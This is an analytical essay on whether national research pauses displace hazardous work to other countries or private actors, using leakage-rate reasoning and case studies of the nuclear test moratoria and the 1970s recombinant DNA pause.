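# Whether national research pauses displaced hazardous work to other countries and private actors

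## What it means for a pause to displace research, and how that could be shown

A research pause, or moratorium, is a halt, intended to be temporary, to a defined kind of work. It can rest on a law, a funding rule, an international agreement or a pledge among scientists. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) places it between consent and prohibition, since the work may afterwards restart, with or without new controls, or end for good. Governments and scientists have paused nuclear test explosions, DNA splicing, research on human embryos and experiments that make viruses spread more easily. Some people now want a pause on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI systems at a given time.

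Opponents of research pauses often argue that a pause will move the work to another country or into private hands, often with weaker safeguards, rather than stop it. If they are right, the pausing country loses its research, and perhaps its researchers, while the hazard stays the same or grows. But a pause by one country can still make the world safer if only a small part of the work moves. Whether it does depends largely on how much work moves, and opponents usually give no estimate of that.

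### What can happen elsewhere

Displacement, or leakage, is extra work that a pause causes, done either by people outside the pause or by the restricted people somewhere else. It takes two forms. In relocation, the restricted team or company moves its work elsewhere. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, describes a Los Angeles physician who took a gene-therapy experiment to patients in Israel and Italy while his university's review board was still withholding approval. In substitution, someone else takes up the work because the restricted team has stopped. For example, a private clinic might start an experiment that a public university dropped when its grant ended.

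Conservation researchers make the same distinction. In *Time to fix the biodiversity leak*, Balmford, Ball and colleagues (2025) call it activity-shifting leakage when loggers who lose access to one forest cut another. They call it market leakage when the lost timber raises prices and leads other loggers, perhaps in other countries, to cut more.

The second mechanism applies only partly to research. When a laboratory stops, no price rises, but the race for a discovery, a patent or a weapon becomes easier for others to win. That may draw new people in. But rivals who were hurrying because they feared losing may also slow down, so it isn't obvious in advance whether others will do more of the research or less.

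Continuation by others and readiness to resume can also be mistaken for displacement. Continuation by others is work outside the pause that would have happened without it, as when a foreign laboratory carries on with a programme that was planned and funded before the pause. This can still be a good argument against pausing, since the hazard persists and the pausing side falls behind. Readiness to resume is preparation, open or secret, by a party to the pause so that it can restart quickly, as when a government observing a nuclear test ban keeps its test site staffed. This affects how long the pause delays work but does not move any of it elsewhere.

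### The leakage rate

The leakage rate, L, compares what started elsewhere with what stopped:

L = extra work elsewhere ÷ work prevented at home

A pause removes hazard equal to the work prevented times the hazard of each unit of it. It adds hazard equal to the extra work elsewhere times the hazard of each unit there. The total falls only if the amount added is smaller than the amount removed, and dividing one by the other gives the condition:

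L × (hazard per unit elsewhere ÷ hazard per unit at home) < 1

The left-hand side is the risk-weighted leakage.

Here is an invented example. A country pauses a line of research and ten experiments stop. Three extra experiments start abroad as a result, so L is 30%. If the foreign laboratories are as careful as the domestic ones, the pause has removed 70% of the hazard it aimed at. Now suppose each foreign experiment is four times as hazardous. Risk-weighted leakage is then 30% × 4, or 120%. The pause has removed ten units of hazard and added twelve, and the world is worse off even though seven fewer experiments took place. (The break-even point at this leakage rate is a hazard ratio of about 3.3.)

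In the same example, L would be too high if it included foreign experiments that would have happened anyway. If foreign laboratories would have run twenty such experiments without the pause and ran twenty-three after it, the pause added three. Dividing those three by the ten that stopped gives the correct figure of 30%, whereas dividing all twenty-three by ten gives 230%.

The denominator should also exclude work that would have stopped without the pause. If two of the ten domestic teams would have run out of money anyway, the pause prevented eight experiments, and L rises to 37.5%. Because a pause is temporary, it only postpones much of the work it seems to prevent. An experiment that restarts after a year was absent for that year only, whereas a laboratory that has moved abroad may stay there.

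### Leakage of carbon and timber

The idea comes from climate economics. A country that puts a price on carbon may cut its own emissions while its imports, and the emissions from producing them, rise. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives the limiting case, in which a Dutch carbon price cuts emissions from Dutch power stations by one tonne, but the Netherlands' extra electricity imports raise emissions elsewhere in the European trading system by one tonne. Leakage is then 100%, and total emissions do not fall.

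Measured rates tend to be lower. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimates a median rate of about 3% and an average of 14% across 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The average is higher because small open economies and emission-heavy sectors such as basic metals leak far more than the typical case.

Leakage can also be negative. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a review of 64 studies, cites evidence that companies under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes also cut emissions at sites the schemes did not cover. Similarly, L would be negative if laboratories outside a research pause decided to copy it.

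Leakage rates in timber can be high. Balmford and colleagues cite an analysis of US government action to protect old forests in the Pacific Northwest. The annual harvest there fell by about 2.1 billion board-feet, and the harvest elsewhere in North America rose by 1.7 billion in response, a leakage rate of about 81%.

Nobody has shown that research has the same leakage rate as steel or softwood, but those two rates illustrate how much leakage affects whether a pause reduces hazard. At 14% leakage, a pause would increase the total hazard only if the displaced work were more than about seven times as hazardous per unit as the paused work, while at 81% it would only have to be about a quarter more hazardous.

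Conservation is in one respect a better model than climate economics, because wildlife, like laboratory safety, differs from place to place. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so climate economists can mostly leave out the hazard ratio. Balmford and colleagues work through two simplified restoration schemes of 1,000 square kilometres each, and in both they assume a leakage rate of 100%, meaning that farmers elsewhere replace all of the lost crop. Restoring Brazilian soy land still probably helps wildlife overall, because most of the replacement soy grows in countries with less wildlife to lose. Restoring British arable land harms wildlife overall, because the replacement grain and oilseed come largely from countries with more wildlife to lose.

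### Funding rules, bans and pledges

Where research can move depends on whom the pause binds. Herzog and Parson describe a moratorium by its scope, its conditions for ending, and its actors, meaning both those who adopt it and those it binds.

A funding pause binds only those who take the funder's money. Companies, charities and private clinics in the same country remain free to continue, as does everyone abroad, so the pause can displace research without moving it to another country. Cook-Deegan writes that the US Congress knew privately funded embryo research would continue when it barred federal money for such work. Governments sometimes ask privately funded researchers to observe the same limits voluntarily. President Clinton did so in 1997 when he barred federal money for human cloning, and the Obama administration did so in 2014 when it paused funding for some gain-of-function research,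 meaning experiments expected to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

A legal ban binds everyone in the territory, whoever funds the work. German law, for instance, makes it a crime to alter human genes in a way that children will inherit. A ban does not bind foreign laboratories, and it binds residents who travel only if it also applies to what they do abroad. Some rules do apply abroad, such as the US regulations on human subjects, which covered researchers at any institution that had signed up to them, including when those researchers worked overseas.

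A voluntary pledge can cover researchers in several countries more easily than either, since no parliament has to pass it. In January 2012, 39 leading influenza researchers announced that they would halt one kind of bird-flu experiment for sixty days. But a pledge binds only those who make it, and Herzog and Parson point out that a group restraining itself often has only persuasion to keep its members to their word. Persuasion may still be effective, as Cook-Deegan reports no known violation of the voluntary halt in the 1970s to work on recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, usually copied inside bacteria).

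The expected length of a pause probably matters too. Cook-Deegan complains that people often say "moratorium" when they mean a ban but don't want to call it one. Scientists have little reason to move their laboratories and families abroad if they expect to resume their research in a year, but much more if they suspect that the temporary rule is permanent.

### Containment levels

Biology has at least a rough scale for comparing safeguards. The 1976 US rules on recombinant DNA set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and filtered exhaust air. Biosafety levels 1 to 4 later took over the same role for work with microbes generally. Level 2 limits access and requires a ventilated cabinet for steps likely to cause splashes or sprays. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled,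 and adds, among other things, airflow that runs inward from the corridor. Level 4 adds sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply.

The levels have practical consequences. One Harvard laboratory in the 1970s never got its certificate for the second-strictest level because its ventilation was inadequate.

However, these levels only rank laboratories. If an experiment moves from a level 3 laboratory to a level 2 laboratory, the hazard per experiment has very likely gone up, but the scale doesn't show whether it has doubled or risen a hundredfold, and the formula above can't be used without that number. A high level also doesn't guarantee good practice. A series of safety lapses at supposedly secure US federal laboratories led up to the 2014 funding pause.

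### Four tests for a claim of displacement

Anyone who says that a particular pause drove work elsewhere should be able to answer four questions.

1. Timing: did the work start, or expand, after the pause? If it was already under way, or already had its funding, it is continuation by others.
2. Cause: is there a record that the pause was the reason? A letter, a grant application, a contract or sworn testimony would do. A date by itself won't, because research grows for all sorts of reasons.
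3. Amount: how much work moved, compared with how much stopped? A single scientist on a plane is a real case of relocation and may still be a tiny leakage rate.
4. Safeguards: were they weaker at the new place, for the same kind of experiment?

Even when a case meets the tests of timing and cause, the pause can be well worth having if little work moved or if the work was done just as carefully in its new setting.

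### Forecasts, secrecy and missing baselines

Most of what people say about displacement they say beforehand, as a prediction. Scientists facing a pause warn that colleagues will leave, and companies warn that competitors will take over. Such warnings may be sincere and well informed, but they come from people with something to lose. (The bias can point the other way as well. Balmford and colleagues note that conservationists have reason to be too optimistic about leakage, because counting it shrinks their reported successes.)

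Carbon pricing is a rare case where forecasts of leakage can be compared with results. Chen and colleagues pooled 25 modelling studies, which predicted leakage of about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. After-the-fact studies of international trade in goods found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. This does not quite refute the models, because the observational studies are few and cannot measure leakage across a whole economy. European governments had also given vulnerable industries generous free permits, so the policy studied was milder than a full carbon price.

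Leakage did occur through investment. Companies under several carbon-pricing schemes put new plants or subsidiaries in places without a carbon price, a route that many models had left out by assuming that capital does not relocate. So the forecasts seem to have overestimated leakage through trade and missed leakage through investment. This suggests that studies of research pauses should track where companies build their next laboratory and where young scientists take their first job, as well as where experiments are done.

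A lack of evidence that work moved is hard to interpret, because people who move work to escape a rule have reason to keep quiet. The physician who went to Israel and Italy at first denied having done the experiments. Private work may also go unnoticed without anyone lying. Cook-Deegan had heard reports of a pregnancy involving a contested egg-transfer technique, apparently at a private institution, but could not even find out which country it was in.

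The missing baseline is even harder to fix. No one publishes the number of risky experiments each country would have run in a year without a pause. Experiments also aren't interchangeable units like the board-feet in which foresters publish timber harvests. Papers, patents, grants and job moves can serve as proxies, but they appear late and omit secret work.

A lack of recorded cases is therefore stronger evidence for some kinds of work than for others. Seismographs on other continents can detect a large nuclear explosion, so if none picks one up, there probably wasn't one. An experiment on a dish of cells in a private clinic may leave no trace outsiders could find.

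## The nuclear test moratoria of 1958–61 and 1985–87

Nuclear tests are easier to count than most other paused work, and the test moratoria left good records on both sides, including diplomatic minutes, Soviet party papers and the memoirs of a Soviet bomb designer. The first moratorium has a poor reputation because the Soviet Union ended it in 1961 with a huge series of tests, and many people in Washington concluded that Moscow had long been preparing in secret. They were at least partly right, but preparing to resume tests is not the same as displacing them to other countries or private actors.

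### The halt of November 1958

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting nuclear tests on its own. This put the US government under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Moscow gave up little at first, since it had just finished a large series of tests, as Time's *The Atom* pointed out later that year. The United States went ahead with its long-planned series in the Pacific. On 22 August President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, provided the Soviet Union did not resume.

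The Soviet halt did not last. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wanted his country to wait at least a year before testing again and to invest in computers, so that calculation could replace many tests. In September 1958 he proposed this to Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, who took it to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev rejected the idea, and new tests followed within a couple of months. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023) reproduces the page of Sakharov's memoirs that recounts the episode.

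After Eisenhower named 31 October 1958 as the date for stopping, US laboratories also rushed to complete another test series in Nevada during September and October. Announcing a halt in advance gives people time to bring work forward, and the halt did not prevent tests that were moved from 1959 to October 1958.

Talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first week. Eisenhower (1958) publicly complained about these tests on 7 November in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*. The Soviet Union then stopped as well.

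The halt rested on separate public statements, with no treaty, inspectors or agreed definition of a test. It covered only explosions, and both sides went on designing and building bombs. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* had stressed in August 1958 that stopping tests was not in itself a measure of disarmament. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt to the end of the year. The next day, Time reported, the Soviet Union announced that it would not resume testing until another country did.

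By then some Americans wanted to resume testing. New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, argued on television for resuming tests underground, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. In a December telegram listed in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the physicist Harold Brown advised the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US bomb programme, that foolproof detection of tests was impossible and that the country should resume testing.

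Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced on 29 December that the moratorium would expire two days later. The United States would then consider itself free to test, but would give notice first. Meanwhile it would continue weapons research, development and "laboratory-type experimentation". From January 1960, the United States therefore had only a policy of not testing for the time being. The Soviet Union's conditional promise not to test was still in force when France exploded its first bomb six weeks later.

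### Khrushchev's return to testing

At 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August 1961, the news agency TASS broadcast that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the US government already knew this from intelligence, and the White House replied about two hours later. On 1 September the Soviet Union exploded a bomb in the atmosphere near Semipalatinsk in Central Asia.

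The series included some 50 tests, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, published early in 1962. On 30 October a bomber carried the largest bomb to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya (Wellerstein 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). Time put its yield at nearly 60 megatons, equivalent to nearly 60 million tons of TNT, but Smithsonian Magazine's later *Russia Declassifies Video 1961 Largest Hydrogen Bomb Ever Detonated* gives 50. The bomb could have yielded about twice as much if its designers had not put lead where uranium would normally go.

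Because yields vary widely, the number of explosions is a poor measure of hazard. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov had calculated that one megaton from a "clean" bomb, designed to leave little fallout, would cause 6,600 deaths worldwide over 8,000 years through radioactive carbon. At that rate, the October test alone would cause about 330,000 deaths. His method assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk. The American physicist Edward Teller and most of Sakharov's Soviet colleagues thought testing was practically safe.

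Khrushchev explained his reasons to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, within a week of the first test. According to the Soviet minutes of 6 September, he mainly cited Western threats over Berlin (University of Maryland Digital Archive, *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers*, 1961). He also claimed that the Soviet Union had carried out less than a third as many explosions as the United States, Britain and France together. The next day, he added that France had tested throughout the Geneva talks and that the inspections America wanted amounted to espionage (University of Maryland Digital Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India*, 1961).

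These are Khrushchev's own justifications, and he was not careful with facts. On 7 September he told Nehru that the biggest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons. The Soviet Union tested a larger one seven weeks later, so either the plan had changed or he was misleading Nehru. Time reported that he had been franker with two visiting British politicians, telling them he had resumed testing to shock the West into negotiating over Germany.

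### When the Soviet preparations began

American estimates of the Soviet head start varied. In the days after the first explosion, Time wrote that Khrushchev had decided against a test ban at least six months earlier. Later that autumn, Time's *The Atom* reported that most military experts and scientists thought such a rapid series of tests must have taken at least a year to prepare. Some suspected that the Soviet Union had been testing secretly underground all along.

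Officials heard a more careful estimate in private. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* includes the minutes of a meeting after the series at which the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, asked Herbert Scoville of the CIA how long the Soviet Union had been preparing. Scoville replied that the logistics had probably begun in spring 1961 and the heavy build-up in the north probably not until July. He said design work had obviously gone on vigorously since 1958. By his estimate, the logistics took about half a year at most, and he did not treat design work, which the United States was also doing, as a sign of bad faith.

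Sakharov's account is compatible with this. In July 1961 Khrushchev called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and announced that testing would resume. Sakharov objected that new tests would achieve little technically and damage international security. According to sakharov.space, a site about the physicist's life, Khrushchev answered that he would be a jellyfish, not a head of government, if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov dates the clash to 10 July in the memoir extracts in Time's *Sakharov*. He then helped prepare the tests.

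The first explosion came 53 days after that meeting. Nobody could organise some 50 nuclear tests from nothing in that time, so much of the preparation must have been done beforehand. This is consistent with Sakharov's account of when Khrushchev told the scientists, because officials may have begun moving equipment months earlier without telling them.

Later work in Soviet archives shows how Soviet designers saved some of the time. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021), also by Wellerstein, traces the casing of the largest bomb, whose test was the most alarming of the series, to a design of 1956. The designers dropped that project but stored the casing. In 1961 they decided to fill it with a much more efficient bomb, based on a breakthrough they had made in 1958, the year the moratorium began.

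The lead time of a large series therefore shows that a government kept its ability to test and began spending money on using it some months ahead. It can't show when the leader decided to test, because a prudent government prepares for decisions it may never make. It also can't show that Khrushchev agreed to the 1958 halt in order to get ahead, or that anyone tested in secret. The best evidence for an early decision would be a Soviet order dated before the July meeting, but the American estimates are inferred from the pace of the tests and from intelligence about movements.

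### American readiness to resume

In January 1958, before the halt began, Eisenhower approved a study of what each side would lose if testing stopped and whether anyone could monitor a ban. The physicist Hans Bethe chaired the working group, which included Brown, Scoville and people from the weapons laboratories and the armed forces. The CIA contributed an appendix on how a moratorium beginning in September 1958 would affect Soviet weapons. Killian sent the report to the White House in March (*Transmittal of Report*, 1958).

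The group described even its baseline, the estimates of Soviet capability at the end of 1958, as mere extrapolations from past progress. Without knowing what the Soviet Union would have achieved by testing, nobody could say precisely how much progress a halt would prevent.

The group was more confident about monitoring. It wanted about 70 observation stations in the Soviet Union and China, along with mobile inspection teams and some overflight rights. It thought that with this system, the Soviet Union could not significantly improve its weapons by cheating without a great risk of getting caught, unless it used only small explosions. The system would take about two years to build after an agreement, and the halt began without it.

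The report also repeated a forecast from a 1957 intelligence estimate that if Soviet leaders badly needed to test and had a reasonable chance of being detected, they would probably denounce a moratorium openly and falsely accuse the West rather than cheat. American officials therefore planned for an open break. The forecast proved nearly right in August 1961, when Moscow blamed NATO and the French tests.

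Teller, who ran the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, expected a continued halt to slow weapons development very markedly, but he hoped for one or perhaps two generations of progress in some areas through more elaborate calculation and more generous use of nuclear material. Research notes on official correspondence, in an online archive kept by the human rights group ICAAD, record his view. Teller also reported that about 150 people at Livermore were still working directly on testing, down from 350 during the 1958 Pacific series, so that the laboratory could test underground or in deep space if the government decided to. Sakharov had urged much the same programme on Khrushchev, with calculation in place of explosions, but he wanted it as a way to stop testing, whereas Teller wanted to keep weapons work going until testing resumed.

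Other records show the same pattern. Livermore began a major expansion of its computers in 1960 to simulate tests, according to a laboratory history in the ICAAD archive. Notes in the same archive show that the 1960 plans at Los Alamos, the older weapons laboratory in New Mexico, included very small weapons and "pure fusion" ones, and that the estimated budget rose from $68.5 million for fiscal 1961 to $77.5 million for 1962. The military task force for Pacific tests opened an office in Albuquerque on 15 January 1960 to continue planning future tests, according to another ICAAD document. Bankhardt (1959), written the day after Eisenhower's statement, is a draft reply to inquiries about how ready the country was to resume testing and what it was doing to improve that readiness.

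By the early summer of 1961 some American officials had proposed a timetable for resuming nuclear tests. An unsigned paper described in the ICAAD notes recommended that the president first announce test preparations and then, probably in August, announce that underground testing would begin. The expected gains it listed included lighter weapons and data for missile defence. President Kennedy was still studying the question when the Soviet Union acted. But within weeks of the Kremlin meeting, and before Moscow had announced anything, American officials were drafting plans to resume testing.

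Both governments kept their designers at work and retained some ability to test, though the Soviet Union was readier. Within days of the first Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered US testing to resume, but the Pacific series, almost all of it atmospheric, did not begin until 25 April 1962. By the end of that year the Atomic Energy Commission had announced 61 shots in Nevada and 36 in the Pacific, according to the Commission's history in the ICAAD archive. With the Soviet tests of autumn 1961, that makes about 150 explosions in sixteen months, not counting any Soviet tests in 1962. The halt therefore seems to have postponed a good part of the testing it stopped, though some of the rush came from the renewed arms race rather than a backlog.

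### The Los Alamos experiments

The United States came closest to testing during the halt in a set of secret experiments, which *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) described a quarter of a century later. The experiments dealt with the safety of weapons in accidents. A nuclear bomb uses ordinary explosive to squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium. Designers wanted to be sure that their weapons were "one-point safe", meaning that the core would produce no nuclear explosion if an accident set off the explosive at a single point.

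Designers at Los Alamos used the early part of the moratorium to reanalyse puzzling test results from 1958. In June 1959 two of them reported that the results seemed to depend on exactly where the explosive ignited. Four types of weapon that had entered service in 1958 might therefore be unsafe. The military stopped some production and severely restricted handling. Redesigning the weapons seemed to require new tests, which the moratorium ruled out.

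So Los Alamos proposed a smaller experiment. Its staff would assemble a weapon with too little nuclear material for a chain reaction and fire the explosive. They would then repeat this with slightly more material each time until a faint reaction appeared, and work out from that how the full weapon would behave. Eisenhower decided in September 1959 to go ahead, and the commission later limited the nuclear energy released to the equivalent of one pound of explosive. His final approval reached the laboratory in a message dated 31 December, two days after he said publicly that laboratory-type experiments would continue. According to the message, such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

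Los Alamos carried out 35 underground shots, the first on 12 January 1960. Livermore carried out fewer, in Nevada. The largest shot, in June 1961, released nuclear energy equal to four-tenths of a pound of explosive. The government had a public announcement ready in case it needed one, but hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until Eisenhower's science adviser published his memoirs in 1976.

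These experiments can hardly be called a violation. They could contribute almost nothing to new weapon designs, and Scoville later agreed, when he was a prominent opponent of testing, that they were not bomb tests. But the US government decided alone and in secret that they were allowed. If US intelligence had found Soviet scientists setting off small amounts of plutonium underground in 1960, many people in Washington would surely have called it cheating. Seismographs cannot detect explosions this small, so the lack of recorded Soviet experiments of this kind is only weak evidence that there were none.

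The programme also helped the United States resume testing. When the safety problem appeared, less than a year into the halt, many of the testing experts at Los Alamos had already moved to other work. Assembling a new team for the experiments restored some of the lost expertise. Laboratories lose their readiness to test unless they pay people to maintain it, which is partly why both governments kept their laboratories busy.

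Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a test moratorium. They were writing for a weapons laboratory, but some evidence supports them. Los Alamos could make one weapon safer only because it had happened to test the safer version before 1958. In 1966 a B-52 bomber crashed near Palomares, Spain, and the ordinary explosive in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt write that the modification had cut the risk of a sizeable nuclear blast there by a factor of over 1,000. A safety change to another weapon had to wait until after testing resumed, because nobody knew whether the safe version would work.

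The leakage formula leaves out this harm. A pause that stops safety experiments along with other work can raise the hazard at home even when no work moves elsewhere. In this case the pause also reduced the hazard, because it gave the designers time to find the flaw.

### France's first bomb

France exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara in February 1960, fifteen months into the halt, and had carried out four tests by September 1961. This is the obvious candidate for displacement, since France was outside the pause and began testing during it.

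But France was well on its way to a bomb before the others stopped testing. In April 1957 the CIA rated France the country most capable of becoming the fourth nuclear power, with money as its main difficulty, according to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2013). France exploded a bomb in early 1960, so its work on plutonium and a test site must also have been well advanced by November 1958.

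The halt probably did not encourage France to test a bomb in 1960. France wanted its own bomb whether or not others were improving theirs, and it kept testing whatever they did. It later refused to join the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up tests in the atmosphere, and it went on testing there until 1974.

The halt could have influenced when France tested. Time reported that Soviet leaders saw a test ban partly as a way to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the French may have hurried to test before a treaty made it harder. If so, the Geneva talks affected French testing mainly by making it happen earlier. Supporting this claim would require a French document.

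Even if all four French tests counted as displacement, the leakage rate would be low. If the halt prevented only 50 tests by the three powers, roughly the number the Soviet Union alone carried out in the autumn of 1961, four displaced tests would be a leakage rate of 8%. The spread of nuclear weapons to another country is a separate and perhaps larger hazard, but France would have become a nuclear power even without the moratorium.

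The French tests gave Khrushchev an argument for resuming Soviet testing, but they were probably a minor reason for his decision. He waited a year and a half after the first French test, then acted during a crisis over Berlin. Continued testing by other countries can therefore shorten a pause even if the pause did not displace the work to them.

### The Soviet halt of 1985–87

The second moratorium is in some ways a better test of displacement, because only the Soviet Union stopped testing. Mikhail Gorbachev's government announced at the end of July 1985 that it would halt all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It extended the halt three times, the last after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. The United States declined to join. By then both countries tested only underground.

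In a paper dated 8 December 1986, senior Soviet officials told the party leadership that the United States had conducted 23 nuclear tests during the Soviet moratorium (University of Maryland Digital Archive, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986). About ten days later, a public Soviet statement put the number at 24, four of them unannounced, according to a Reuters report (The Press, *Soviet N-tests to resume*, 1986). Another American test in between would explain the difference.

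Leakage should be most likely in this case, because the Soviet Union's main rival remained entirely free to test. But the 24 American tests during the halt count as leakage only if the United States added them because the Soviet Union had stopped. Gordon (1986), in *Soviet Reported Acting to Begin New Atom Tests*, cites an estimate of about 24 Soviet explosions a year before the halt, of which about 14 were weapons tests and the rest mostly for construction. At that pace, the halt had prevented about 19 weapons tests by mid-December 1986. Dividing 24 by 19 gives a leakage rate of about 126%, but this assumes that the United States would otherwise have carried out no tests. Even a 50% rate would require nine or ten of the 24 to be additional tests.

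The Soviet count of 24 American tests in a little over sixteen months works out to between 17 and 18 a year. The public record at the time was too incomplete to show whether this was an increase, because the United States did not announce all its tests. Comparing the Soviet count with only the announced tests from earlier years would exaggerate any increase.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that American testing did not speed up. Soviet officials, who wanted to embarrass Washington, complained that the Americans had kept testing, but neither the party paper nor the Reuters report of the public statement includes a complaint that they had tested faster. In March 1986 an American official also told Gordon that the United States had adjusted its schedule to give Moscow time to consider an invitation to visit a test site. Three months had then passed since the last announced US test, whereas in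 recent years the Americans had tested earlier in the year. Neither point is conclusive, but they suggest that the American programme continued much as it would have anyway, perhaps with a short delay for diplomatic reasons.

The same article reported that the Soviet Union was preparing to test. Satellite photographs showed workers digging holes and tunnels for nuclear devices and moving monitoring equipment into a test area. One official said that such work had gone on "from the very beginning" of the moratorium. American experts disagreed about the reason. Some thought Moscow was prudently preparing in case Washington kept refusing to stop testing, while another thought Moscow wanted testing to continue and the United States to take the blame.

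Later events support the first reading, at least for 1986. Officials expected the Soviet Union to finish its test preparations within about three weeks, but it maintained its moratorium for the rest of the year. A government can therefore prepare to test and still not test for many months. This also weakens the argument that the preparations of spring 1961 prove Khrushchev had already decided to resume testing.

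The halt ended more quietly than the first one. The December paper proposed resuming testing only after the first American test of 1987, and at about the rate before the moratorium, to keep the political credit that the Soviet Union had earned. If the government kept to that plan, it never made up for many of the tests missed during the pause.

### How the episodes fare on the four tests

| Episode | Timing | Cause | Amount | Safeguards |
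|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet series from September 1961 | Met: explosions began after the halt | Not met: Khrushchev cited Berlin and a Soviet lag in testing | About 50 tests, but by a party to the halt, so none count as displaced | No evidence of a change |
| Los Alamos experiments, 1960–61 | Met | Met: letters and memoranda show it | 35 tiny shots, also by a party to the halt | Stricter: underground, with almost no nuclear energy |
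| French tests, 1960–61 | Not met: the programme was older than the halt | Not met: no record links them to it | At most 8%, on generous assumptions | No evidence of a difference |
| US tests, 1985–86 | Not met: the programme was already running | Not met | No sign of extra tests, but no firm baseline | The same: underground |

Only the Los Alamos experiments meet the criteria for both timing and cause. They moved work from the Nevada desert to a remote part of the laboratory's land, within the same country and under the same government, and were far smaller than the explosions they replaced. Neither moratorium has a documented case of anyone outside it testing more because others had stopped.

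## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the fear that work would go to Europe, 1974–77

Governments ordered the nuclear test halts and could detect one another's larger explosions. In 1974, by contrast, eleven biologists wrote a letter asking for a halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, and nobody outside a laboratory could have seen a breach. The experiments needed only a small laboratory, several European countries had people able to do them, and there were discoveries and patents to win, so it should have been easy for the work to move there. When Congress considered regulating the research in 1977, some American scientists feared that the country would lose its lead.

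### The letter of July 1974

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first alarm to a proposal by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg had suggested that his graduate student Janet Mertz copy genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can turn cells cancerous, inside the gut bacterium E. coli. Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes might endanger people. He telephoned Berg to dissuade him, and Berg dropped the experiment.

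The technique advanced anyway in the summer of 1973, when another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco to copy frog DNA inside bacteria. Researchers who met at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg for advice.

Berg and ten colleagues responded with the letter, which Science published on 26 July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that such bacteria did not already carry. The other was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. For experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. The letter left much of recombinant DNA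 research open, though people often call it a moratorium on that research.

In the letter, Berg's group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting on the hazards early the following year. Anyone who joined the halt therefore knew roughly when it might end.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

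The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg's committee invited about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that they concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. They still wanted scientists to defer certain experiments. The voluntary halt had lasted seven months. Cook-Deegan writes that NIH's new advisory committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted the draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded research.

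NIH issued its full guidelines on 23 June 1976. It prohibited some experiments and, for each other type, set one of the four levels of physical containment and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would survive poorly if they escaped. At EK1, researchers used the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, which is unlikely to settle in the human gut. At EK2, they had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required the same weakened bacteria, but only after they had been fed to animals to check that they were safe.

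The NIH guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money, but NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Other federal agencies adopted them as working standards.

Researchers with NIH funding also had to follow the American rules when they worked abroad, at least under the version in force from late 1980, which Teichmann (1983) describes in *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research*. NIH could waive those rules, however, if the host country had its own. A scientist with an NIH grant therefore could not avoid regulation by moving to a country without rules, but might get easier terms in a country with weaker ones, if NIH agreed.

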